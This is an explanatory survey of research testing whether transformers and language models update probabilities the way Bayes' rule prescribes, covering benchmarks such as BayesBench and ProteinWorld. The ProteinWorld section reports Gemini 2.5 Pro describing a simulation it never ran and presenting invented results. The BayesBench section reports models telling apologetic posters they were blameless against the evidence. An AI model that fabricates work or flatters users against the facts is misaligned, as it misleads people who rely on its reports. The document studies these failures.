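Ordinary text has no known correct posterior, so it can't show whether a network's inference is exact. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) built artificial tasks with known posteriors, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels. In one task, every sequence uses a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs and reveals the pairs one by one. No two inputs share an output, so the correct prediction for a new input is spread evenly over the unused outputs. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, each with a probability of 25%, so the correct prediction has an entropy of 2 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible pairings, far too many to memorise.

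In a pairing task, a transformer with 2.67 million parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) produced predictions whose entropy differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average. In a task that required tracking the hidden state of a process whose rules came at the start of each sequence, the error was 0.000075 bits. Different distributions can have the same entropy, as 90/10 and 10/90 do, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. The KL divergence in the pairing task stayed below 0.01 nats.

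They then compared four types of network of roughly similar size. An LSTM is an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory. Mamba is a newer, related design in which the input controls what the memory keeps. An MLP is a plain network with no special mechanism for relating positions to each other. A third task, recall, required the network to find the partner of a symbol it had seen earlier.

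| Network | Pairing: entropy error (bits) | Hidden state: entropy error (bits) | Recall: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | about chance |

The log-loss argument implies the same target for all four models, but only the transformer and Mamba came near it on every task, and Mamba was better at tracking the hidden state. The transformer in this comparison had almost the same number of parameters as the network that reached 0.000075 bits, but its error was about 650 times as large, so the details of design and training matter a great deal.

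Agarwal and colleagues trained on sequences with 20 predictions. On sequences with 50, the better transformer's error rose to 0.029 bits, which is still small but nearly 400 times its level at 20. They take the smooth rise as evidence that the network learned a general procedure. Testing only within the training range can be misleading. In a variant with attention (the mechanism that retrieves information from earlier tokens) disabled in the top two layers, the error was only 0.0016 bits at 20 predictions but 1.79 bits at 50.

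In these tasks, the kind of rule is known in advance. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) made the network infer the kind as well. With 16 numbered symbols, the rule might be a shift, which adds the same number to every input and wraps round at 16, or an arbitrary pairing. Suppose the two are equally likely at the start. The first pair always fits some shift, so it doesn't change the odds. A second pair that fits the same shift is certain under the shift rule but has a 1 in 15 chance under an arbitrary pairing, so the odds become 15 to 1 in favor of a shift. A third matching pair multiplies the odds by 14, giving 210 to 1, or a 99.5% probability of a shift.

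A small transformer learned this inference to within 0.12 bits when the tokens were ordinary integers. It failed, with an error of 1.28 bits, when the symbols changed meaning in every sequence and a header gave their new order, although this relabelling would not affect an exact Bayesian. Training a network 112 times larger also failed to find a solution, so capacity was apparently not the obstacle in this shift task. The small transformer handled changing symbols with an error of about 0.01 bits when the rules needed no arithmetic, such as swaps in which A maps to B and B back to A. Dalal and colleagues also tested leading language models on these tasks and found errors roughly 55 times those of the purpose-trained network, but this figure is only a rough guide because they could see just a few of those models' token probabilities.

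### Posteriors inside the network

A network's outputs could match the correct posterior even if the network does not represent that posterior internally. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model and found that a linear probe could recover the posterior over the hidden states from the activations.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) repeated the idea on text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea altered its activations along one of eight directions, each of which subtly changed the choice of words. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, each time to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the text alone. A linear probe on this transformer explained 49% of the variation in the correct posterior over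 the eight directions. The probe's top guess was the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an exact Bayesian observer that knew how the text was made and 12.5% for random guessing.

Most of this success did not require knowledge of the ring. A control network trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere reached 41% on the same documents. Jerpelea attributes the original network's advantage of about 8 points to learning which directions follow which.

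A probe can read information that the network may not use to make predictions, so the stronger studies also alter that information. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained networks with 4,051 parameters on groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stood for a cause with two possible values, and the other two stood for its effects. In one context, each effect matched the cause 80% of the time, so seeing one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 on the matching cause. A second effect raises the odds to 16 to 1 (94%) if it agrees with the first and returns them to even if it disagrees.

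In one context, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the networks to predict the cause from both effects. The networks still did this fairly well. Their KL divergence from the exact answer was about ten times their overall average but far below that of a random baseline. When the researchers altered the internal representation of the cause's probability, the predictions shifted as Bayes' rule implies. These results are better evidence of inference than matching the exact answer on familiar sequences, though the world these networks had to learn was tiny.

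### A second way to infer the task

The exact posterior can predict poorly on an unfamiliar task. Suppose a network has trained only on coins that land heads 25% or 75% of the time. After 90 heads in 100 flips, the correct posterior predictive probability of heads is still 75%, because the training prior rules out anything higher. A network that uses the observed frequency predicts 90%, which is probably closer to the coin's true bias.

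In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found both kinds of prediction in the same small networks. In one experiment with loaded dice, the activations for familiar dice were close to a weighted average of one vector per die, and the weights tracked the posterior over the dice. When they replaced the weights with arbitrary ones, the predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture, and their KL divergence from it fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

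For unfamiliar dice, the networks relied on frequencies in the sequence so far, but only if training had included enough different dice. This frequency information lay in directions almost perpendicular to the vectors for the familiar dice, so the researchers could remove either kind separately. Removing the familiar-dice vectors eliminated all of the networks' gain from context on the common training dice, but only 12% of the gain on unfamiliar dice. Removing the frequency directions eliminated 4% of the gain on the common training dice and 96% of the gain on unfamiliar dice.

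The second method is not Bayesian relative to the training prior. Yan and colleagues point out that it could also be Bayesian inference with a broad prior over all possible dice. The coin formula is an example of such a prior. Whether a network counts as Bayesian therefore depends on which prior it is compared with. A network that followed its training prior exactly would meet the strictest definition but do worse on anything new.

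Yan and colleagues saw similar patterns in pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas. The weight of the correct persona in its activations rose from one third to 0.95. This is the right direction, but the task has no exact posterior against which to check the size of the change.

### The martingale test

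Nobody knows the prior that a large language model acquired from its training text, so researchers often test properties that hold for any prior. One is exchangeability, meaning that the joint probability of the observations is the same in any order. The coin formula has this property. For example, it gives a probability of 1/12 to both heads-heads-tails (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) and tails-heads-heads (1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2). By de Finetti's theorem, any predictor that treats an endless sequence as exchangeable behaves like a Bayesian with some prior over a hidden quantity.

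Exchangeability implies the martingale property, that the expected value of tomorrow's probability equals today's. After one head, the coin formula gives a 2/3 probability of heads. If the next flip is heads, this rises to 3/4, and if it is tails, it falls to 1/2. The first case has a probability of 2/3 and the second 1/3, so the average is

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3

A forecaster whose average came to 0.7 would expect to become more confident without having seen anything new.

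Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They gave models including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of coin flips, such as 50 flips from a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, and had each model generate many continuations. If the martingale property holds, the average share of heads should be the same at the start of the continuations as at the end. Falck and colleagues compared the change in this share with the range that chance would produce in a Bayesian model.

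Most models stayed within the range on continuations of 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more common on continuations of 100 flips. In a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test with sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

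The paper gives a medical example of why exchangeability matters. A company halfway through a drug trial of 100 patients might use a language model to simulate the other 50 and decide whether to stop early. If the model isn't exchangeable, its prediction for a patient can depend on the order in which it simulates the others, although that order has no medical meaning.

The long continuations are weaker evidence than the short ones because, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, a small chance of error at each step adds up. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each flip does so in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations. A good approximation to Bayesian inference would then fail the longer test. The models are also old, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had further training after pretraining, which may have affected their results.

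### What order effects cost

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models are not exchangeable but argue that this does not settle how good their predictions are. They measure a model's extra log loss relative to a Bayesian predictor. When the data come from the Bayesian predictor's own model, the expected extra loss is exactly the sum of the KL divergences at each step. They also prove that, when the order of the evidence is irrelevant, the average extra loss equals the extra loss that would remain after averaging the model's predictions over the possible orders, plus the loss added by using a single order.

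Suppose the correct probability of heads is 2/3, and a model assigns 60% when given the flips in one order and 73% when given them in another. The average KL divergence from the correct probability is about 0.014 bits, nearly all of which comes from using a single order instead of averaging the two predictions. The effect on log loss is minor, since the uncertainty of the flip is 0.92 bits. But someone who acts only when the probability is above 70% would act under one order and not the other.

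Chlon and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models on sequences of 256 symbols, mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions to avoid probabilities near zero. With two possible symbols, as in coin flips, the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions differed from the Bayesian prediction by 0.020 bits and the 14-billion-parameter model's by 0.011 bits. With four possible symbols, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

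Small distances from the Bayesian predictions after 256 symbols are weak evidence for Bayesian inference, because simply counting frequencies gives nearly the same predictions by then. Short sequences are a better test. After four symbols, pure counting gives zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared, while Bayesian inference and the models both give it some. With four possible symbols, the smaller model's predictions were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian predictions than to those from pure counting. This difference almost vanished when the counts included one imaginary observation of each symbol, but that method is the coin formula extended to four symbols, so it is itself Bayesian.

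To find where order effects come from, Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin flips with and without positional encoding. Order had a tiny but clear effect in the models with positional encoding, and none beyond rounding error in those without it. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, restarting the position numbers at each example cut the variation between orders about 21-fold but made predictions slightly worse overall. On a task where the first example was special, the loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66. Removing sensitivity to order everywhere would therefore damage a language model.

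The effect of order on loss also varies by task. On the MMLU exam, averaging over 16 orders of the examples reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.002 nats. On questions that came with several pieces of evidence, averaging over orders reduced its loss by 0.104 nats per token and Llama-3.1-8B's by about 0.01.

Chlon and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues. Chlon and colleagues mostly scored one prediction at a time on data they supplied, whereas Falck and colleagues' earlier test let each model's errors feed into its later predictions. A model can be close to Bayesian at each step and still drift when it generates a long series. The models tested do not carry out exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, but there is good evidence that large language models approximate it closely on simple counting tasks.

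### Starting points, memory and model size

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured models' priors separately from how they update. They asked several open models, most with no more than 9 billion parameters, to complete 50 variants of a sentence like "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. Telling a model how often the coin landed heads did little to correct this. Models not trained to follow instructions still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, mainly when told that the coin always landed the same way.

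Showing actual flips worked better. As few as three noticeably improved the predictions, though even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error came from poor priors rather than faulty updates.

They then switched coins halfway through a series of 100 flips, from 75% heads to 25%. Bayesian updating for a single unchanging coin described the models' predictions less well than a version that gradually forgets. It keeps a running count of heads, α, and of tails, β, and multiplies both by a factor γ below 1 before adding each new flip:

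α ← γα + 1 if heads, β ← γβ + 1 if tails

The predicted probability of heads is α / (α + β). With γ = 0.9, a flip from 20 steps ago has 12% of the weight of the latest one. Forgetting is a mistake if the coin never changes, but it is sensible if the coin may change, as it did here. A Bayesian who expected changes would also give more weight to recent flips.

A model that forgets can also pass the martingale test without being exchangeable. In an extreme case, with γ = 0.5 and starting counts of 1 and 1, the probability of heads is 75% after one head. It then becomes 87.5% after another head or 37.5% after a tail, and the weighted average of these is again 75%, so the martingale property holds. But the order of the flips changes the prediction, which is 37.5% after heads then tails and 62.5% after tails then heads, so the model is not exchangeable.

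Gupta and colleagues found no trend of the approximation improving with size in the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The largest model was often worse than the smaller ones at using the flips. Samanta and colleagues gave a range of models one flip per turn and saw a different pattern, in which smaller models stayed too close to the middle and larger ones often became too confident.

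*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* gives a more favourable answer, using ordinary sentences instead of coins. For example, Imran and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to Shakespeare and to Jane Austen as continuations of "My favourite author is", before and after a sentence about liking social observers. They also measured the probability it assigned to that sentence given each author. By Bayes' rule, the change in the log odds between the authors should equal the log likelihood ratio. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between these two quantities over 6,460 such comparisons.

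The coefficient rose from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 with nearly 15 billion parameters. Across all the models, it had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size. But the coefficient is itself a correlation, so it doesn't measure whether the updates are the right size, and halving every update would leave it unchanged. All the models updated too little. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the slope was 0.46, where exact updating gives 1, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 typically multiplied them by about 3.

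The coefficient also uses the model's own likelihoods, so a model that is wrong about Jane Austen could still get a perfect score. Imran and colleagues tested only base models, so the trend may not hold for chat models.

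## How accurately do models update their stated probabilities on new evidence?

Researchers check a model's updates by giving it problems in which every relevant probability is known and comparing its answers with the correct posteriors. Even when the correct posterior is unknown, they can ask the model for its own prior and likelihoods, combine them by Bayes' rule, and compare the result with the posterior the model gives when asked directly. Models that answer without intermediate steps usually update by the wrong amount. Some recent models in a reasoning mode compute simple posteriors almost exactly when the prompt contains all the numbers, but accurate calculation doesn't help if the model has to supply the numbers and gets them wrong.

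### Reference tests and self-consistency tests

The mammogram problem can serve for either kind of test. If the prompt gives the 1% prevalence and both properties of the test, the correct answer is 9.2%. Now suppose the prompt gives no figures. In reply to separate questions, a model puts the risk of cancer before the test at 2%, the chance of a positive result at 80% with cancer and 10% without it, and the risk after a positive result at 40%. Its own figures imply

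0.02 × 0.80 / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 14%

so the 40% is inconsistent with them, whatever the true risk is. *BASIL* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, and does not assume that the stated numbers correspond to anything inside the model. As with the Shakespeare and Austen test, a model can pass this kind of check with bad figures.

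### A coin, one flip at a time

BayesBench, which Samanta and colleagues released in July 2026, adapts a psychology experiment from the 1960s. People watched someone draw poker chips from one of two bags and estimated, after each draw, which bag it was. Samanta and colleagues tested seven models with public weights and no reasoning mode: Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. (*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, a 2025 paper, has an unrelated benchmark with the same name.)

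In the coin task, the prompt describes a coin with an unknown bias. The true chance of heads is 25%, 50% or 75%. The model then receives 100 flips, one per turn, along with the running totals of heads and tails each time it has to predict the next flip. Samanta and colleagues calculate the model's probability of heads from the probabilities of the tokens for the two answer options, so the model never states a percentage.

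The table tracks an invented sequence of eight coin flips. The exact column uses the coin formula, (1 + h) / (2 + t). The last two columns show hypothetical forecasters, one who takes the square root of the exact odds, which halves the log odds, and one who squares the exact odds, which doubles the log odds.

| Flip | Result | Exact | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 50% | 50% | 50% |
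| 1 | Heads | 67% | 59% | 80% |
| 2 | Heads | 75% | 63% | 90% |
| 3 | Tails | 60% | 55% | 69% |
| 4 | Heads | 67% | 59% | 80% |
| 5 | Heads | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| 6 | Heads | 75% | 63% | 90% |
| 7 | Tails | 67% | 59% | 80% |
| 8 | Heads | 70% | 60% | 84% |

All three forecasters move in the right direction at every flip, so checking only the direction would not distinguish them. Their estimates also don't converge with more evidence. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the exact answer is 74.5%, while the other two forecasters give about 63% and 90%.

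The real models had similar problems. Their probabilities usually moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the three coins more clearly. But smaller models often gave probabilities too close to 50%, and larger ones often moved theirs towards 0% or 100% when the exact answer was still moderate.

The error also depended on how the flips were grouped, especially for small models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average error of 26.4 percentage points with one flip per turn, 15.3 with ten per turn, and 18.2 with all 100 in one message. With one flip per turn, it did worse than if it had answered 50% every time, which would give an error of roughly 18 points.

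Some of the models' errors may come from the test. The exact answer assumes that all biases are equally likely, but the prompt doesn't say so. A model that starts out nearly sure that the coin is fair would therefore seem to update too little. Priors also caused most of the error in the coin tests by Gupta and colleagues.

A prior is a less plausible explanation for overshooting, since 100 flips outweigh most priors, but the readout might explain it. The model's task is to predict the next flip, and the best single prediction for a coin that favours heads is always "heads". A model that puts nearly all its probability on that answer may be doing the task well, even though that probability is a poor estimate of the coin's bias. A test that also asked for a percentage could separate the two explanations.

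### Guessing a viewer's taste

The film task has one more step, because the model has to identify a viewer's type and then predict a rating. Samanta and colleagues derived four types of viewer from real film ratings. The prompt gives each type's share of the population and its average rating for each of 50 films, with labels in place of the titles. The model then sees one viewer's ratings of these films and has to say which type the viewer is and how they will rate another film.

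Samanta and colleagues scored both answers by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Their scale runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 100, for distributions that don't overlap.

| Model | Distance for viewer type | Distance for next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
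| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Larger models were generally better at identifying the viewer, but their distributions for the next rating were further from the exact ones. Overconfidence would produce this pattern. For example, if the exact forecast is 25% for three stars, 50% for four and 25% for five, a model that assigns 100% to four stars has the right average, but its distance from the exact forecast is 50.

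The absolute distances somewhat overstate the models' errors, because the exact calculation uses each type's full distribution of ratings while the models get only averages. But all the models had the same information, so this doesn't explain why the larger ones did worse on the second question. Telling a model which type it had judged most likely improved some of the rating predictions modestly.

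### When the evidence comes from a person

A patient's words are evidence about the illness and also about how the patient talks. Suppose that, before a patient describes the pain, the odds of an emergency are 1 to 9. Accurate patients say "worst pain ever" in 60% of emergencies and 3% of minor cases, so from them the phrase multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability to 69%. If hypochondriacs say it in 90% of emergencies and 60% of minor cases, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the probability is 14%. (These figures are invented.)

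BayesBench tests how models update their probabilities during a conversation, using 100 medical cases at four levels of urgency: emergency, urgent, observation and routine. A language model plays the patient and reveals the symptoms over several messages. Depending on its assigned style, it reports them accurately, exaggerates them, plays them down, or insists on a self-diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 80%, while the smallest stayed much closer to chance. Yet the error in the models' urgency estimates hardly changed during the conversation. Writing the inferred style into the question reduced the error for several medium and large models, so those models had not been making full use of what they had inferred.

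The models also made errors when patients described their symptoms accurately. They recognised emergencies well but misjudged between 54% and 95% of urgent cases, often as emergencies. Larger models tended to rate observation cases as routine. Caution might justify overrating urgency but not underrating it. Five of the seven models gave the correct level a probability 5 to 17 points lower after talking to an accurate patient than after reading the same symptoms as plain notes. The two largest models showed no clear difference.

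The fourth task uses 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The models again either read neutral notes or talked with a simulated poster. Talking with the poster lowered the probability they gave to the poster being at fault, especially early on. Larger models corrected much of this drop as the more relevant facts came out. By the end, talking had increased the error when the poster was at fault and reduced it when the poster was not, so the average error changed little for most models.

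Whether the poster was neutral, apologetic or defensive had no clear effect on the final verdict, but the models pushed back against justified self-blame in 6% to 20% of their replies to apologetic posters, compared with at most 5% of their replies to the others. The smallest Llama model told one apologetic poster that they had done nothing wrong, although the evidence suggested they had.

Neither of these tasks has an exact posterior, because nobody knows how likely a given sentence is under each diagnosis or verdict. The comparisons can show that a style of speech or a conversation moved the estimate, but not how large a correct update would have been.

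### Dutch books within and across conversations

In October 2026 Filbry and colleagues published tests that included models with a reasoning mode. They first checked whether the models' numbers behave like probabilities at all, using 30 scenarios about future events, ten for each of three rules:

- The probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1.
- A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it.
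- Two wordings of the same event must get the same probability.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% probability that it would control at least 75%. A bookmaker could use these probabilities to guarantee the model a loss, by selling it a ticket for 0.80 that pays 1 if Russia controls at least 75%, and buying from it a ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if Russia controls at least 70%. If Russia controls at least 75%, the payouts cancel out and the model loses 0.20. If Russia controls less than 70%, neither ticket pays and the model again loses 0.20. If Russia controls between 70% and 75%, the model also has to pay out 1, so it loses 1.20.

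When each question was asked in a separate conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B broke most of the rules in more than half of the scenarios. When related questions were asked in the same conversation, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and one of the 30 for Gemma. Qwen, an older model without a reasoning mode, also improved markedly.

The improvement is real but easy to overrate, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% only has to subtract it from 100% to pass the first test. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no set of probabilities that persists across conversations. The researchers counted every violation equally, so a gap of one point counts as much as a gap of 20. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so some violations across conversations may be random variation that would also appear if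 they had asked the same question twice.

### Twenty Questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues tested updating with two games. In one, 20 Questions, the model has up to 20 yes/no questions to identify one of 40 animals. After each answer, the researchers ask the model how probable it is that each animal on its current list fits all the answers so far. They compare this with the product of the model's own probabilities for the individual answers. For example, if the model gives the actual answers to two questions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for a yak, and 0.9 and 0.2 for a zebra, the products are 0.72 and 0.18. If those are the only two animals on the list, the yak should get 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 80%. The test measures only self-consistency, so a model can do well even if its beliefs about animals are wrong.

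The second game, ProteinWorld, has a reference posterior. A program generates a world of eight proteins with made-up names and attributes, so the model's knowledge of biology can't help. The prompt contains the prior, the distribution of every attribute for every protein, and a description of six experiments. Filbry and colleagues generated five worlds and hid each of the eight proteins once in each, for 40 runs of six experiments.

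In a small example, four proteins are equally likely at first, and one experiment measures a Helix-Torsion Index of −1.47. For Xylocorein, this index follows a bell curve with a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43, and its height at −1.47 is 0.354. For Nebulase, the height is 0.012. The other two proteins are practically impossible given this measurement. The likelihood ratio of Xylocorein to Nebulase is therefore about 29 to 1, and the correct posterior is 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase.

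Gemma 4 31B without reasoning answered 64.3% and 35.7%. It correctly identified the most likely candidate and ruled out two proteins, but it multiplied the odds by only 1.8 when the evidence called for a factor of 29. With reasoning, it wrote out the calculation and got 96.7% and 3.3%.

Results were similar in the full runs, where Filbry and colleagues tested five models without reasoning: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6. In both games, the KL divergence from the correct posterior was large after only a few steps. By the end, the probability every model gave the true answer was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian playing the same game. That gap reflects both errors in updating and the less informative experiments that wrong beliefs lead to later.

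The two Gemma 4 models and Qwen 3.6 also have a reasoning mode. With it on, their KL divergence in ProteinWorld was close to zero regardless of how many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the exact Bayesian. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off when the model ran out of tokens. The models spent thousands of tokens rechecking posteriors they had already got right, so the method uses a lot of compute if a system has to update after every experiment.

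Reasoning also helped in 20 Questions, where Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This evidence is weaker because Filbry and colleagues used token probabilities for the models without reasoning and stated probabilities for those with it, so the improvement could be partly due to the change in measurement. ProteinWorld is a fairer comparison because all the models stated their probabilities.

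### When no formula gives the answer

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on each other in complicated ways and the experiments are noisy. The likelihoods have no simple formula, but a computer can estimate them by drawing many random proteins of each type and averaging how probable the observed results are across them. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on this version, with and without the ability to run Python code.

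Without code, Gemini set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation. It then described running one and reported results, although it could not run one. When told not to simulate, it used a rough analytical argument. The table gives its answers for one four-protein example and their KL divergence from the reference posterior, computed here from the rounded figures.

| Protein | Invented simulation | Rough argument | With code | Reference |
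|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.001 | |

The rough argument scores worse than the invented simulation because it rules out two proteins that together have a 42% chance of being the right one. But the invented simulation may be more dangerous in practice, since a reader who trusts the described method has no reason to doubt the numbers.

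When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples per protein, and its answer differed from the reference by little more than sampling noise. It also matched the exact Bayesian's performance across all runs. Gemma 4 31B recognised that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation instead of inventing simulation results.

These results led Filbry and colleagues to question systems such as BED-LLM, which uses a language model only to estimate individual likelihoods and does the rest of the calculation outside it. When three reasoning models were instructed to carry out the whole procedure themselves on 20 Questions, they found the animal about as often as BED-LLM did, and sometimes more often. The comparison measured only these success rates, so it doesn't show that the models' probabilities were equally good.

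BayesBench used models from 2024, and the strongest commercial model in Filbry and colleagues' tests was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026. The near-exact answers probably still reflect what current models can do when given all the numbers, but the failures of models without reasoning may be partly out of date.

### Why a correct update can give a worse answer

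Outside such games, a model has to supply its own likelihoods. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study published in May, measures the information processing gap, which is the deviation of a model's update from the Bayesian one. According to Filbry and colleagues, the method multiplies the model's own prior by its own likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses, then takes the KL divergence between the result and the model's answer. A gap of zero means that the model's posterior follows exactly from its own prior and likelihoods.

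Chen and colleagues tested several ways for models to incorporate evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better task performance than exact Bayesian ones, which the researchers take as a sign that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

Suppose, for example, that a patient has fever, chills and sweating, and the prior odds of a certain infection are 1 to 9. A model judges each symptom to be four times as likely with the infection as without it, and treats the three as independent. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which gives a probability of 88%. But if these symptoms always occur together, the second and third add no evidence, and the odds should rise only fourfold, to a probability of 31%.

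A cautious heuristic that multiplies the odds by 2 for each symptom, instead of 4, gives a probability of 47%. This violates Bayes' rule given the model's own figures, but it is much closer to the truth than the "correct" update, because updating too little partly offsets the other error. The heuristic's expected Brier score is 0.24, compared with 0.54 for the "correct" update.

So a model with a small information processing gap can still give untrustworthy probabilities, and forcing it to obey Bayes' rule can make its answers worse if its likelihoods are bad. The heuristic isn't generally better either. If the three symptoms had been independent, 88% would have been right and 47% far too low. Another possible explanation for Chen and colleagues' result is that the likelihoods a model states when asked poorly reflect what it has learned, while its direct answers draw on better information.

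Other evidence suggests that reasoning does not correct bad likelihoods. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested reasoning models on optimisation problems in which the results of each round guide the next choice. The models inferred more from new data than a rational agent would. Their beliefs changed most at the first step, when they switched from relying on prior knowledge alone to using measurements. In ProteinWorld, by contrast, the prompt specifies how much each measurement should count.

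A model may also leave the right hypothesis off its list. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, reports a study in which researchers gave 21 models the facts of 29 published medical cases step by step. The models were good at the final diagnosis, but more than 80% of the time, all of them failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should still consider. The study scored diagnoses, not probabilities, but the failure matters for updating because Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a condition the model hasn't listed.

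### Base-rate neglect and other human-like errors

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is when interpreting specific evidence. The gynaecologists who misjudged the mammogram made this error. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, report a severe form of it in Llama 3.1 70B. While playing two-player poker, the model estimated what kind of hand its opponent held and misjudged the share of very weak hands.

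Ilanyan and Jain compared 1,084 of the model's estimates with two reference posteriors, one based only on the possible cards and the other also on the opponent's actions. The estimates were slightly but clearly closer to the first. The model therefore both neglected how common weak hands are and gave too little weight to the opponent's play.

Reasoning can also make a model more like people without bringing it closer to Bayes' rule, since people deviate from the rule too. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) reports that written reasoning brought the way models accumulate evidence closer to the human pattern, but left a gap in how they chose which evidence to collect. The resemblance is also incomplete in the probabilities models state. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models favoured the two ends of the scale and rarely gave probabilities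 in the middle.

### Condemning others for using base rates

In a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues, participants used base rates themselves, taking into account that a doctor is more likely to be a man, but judged another person harshly for doing the same. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in more than 5,000 trials.

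The first experiment, run 420 times per model, described a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Before any evidence, GPT-4o typically gave a probability of 73% that the man was the doctor, and Claude 67%. The models then learned which of the two had performed surgery and gave a new probability. They also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. Both models updated in the right direction and came close to the posterior implied by their initial probabilities and surgery estimates.

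The models' likelihoods were much more rigid than people's. In at least 99% of sessions, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, whereas many human participants allowed for a few. If no nurses perform surgery, Bayes' rule implies that whoever performed surgery is certainly the doctor. Claude answered 100% in all 210 sessions when it gave its likelihoods first, but typically answered 95% when it gave them last. The 95% answer is inconsistent with a likelihood of zero, but it is arguably a better estimate, since a few nurses might have done something that counts as surgery.

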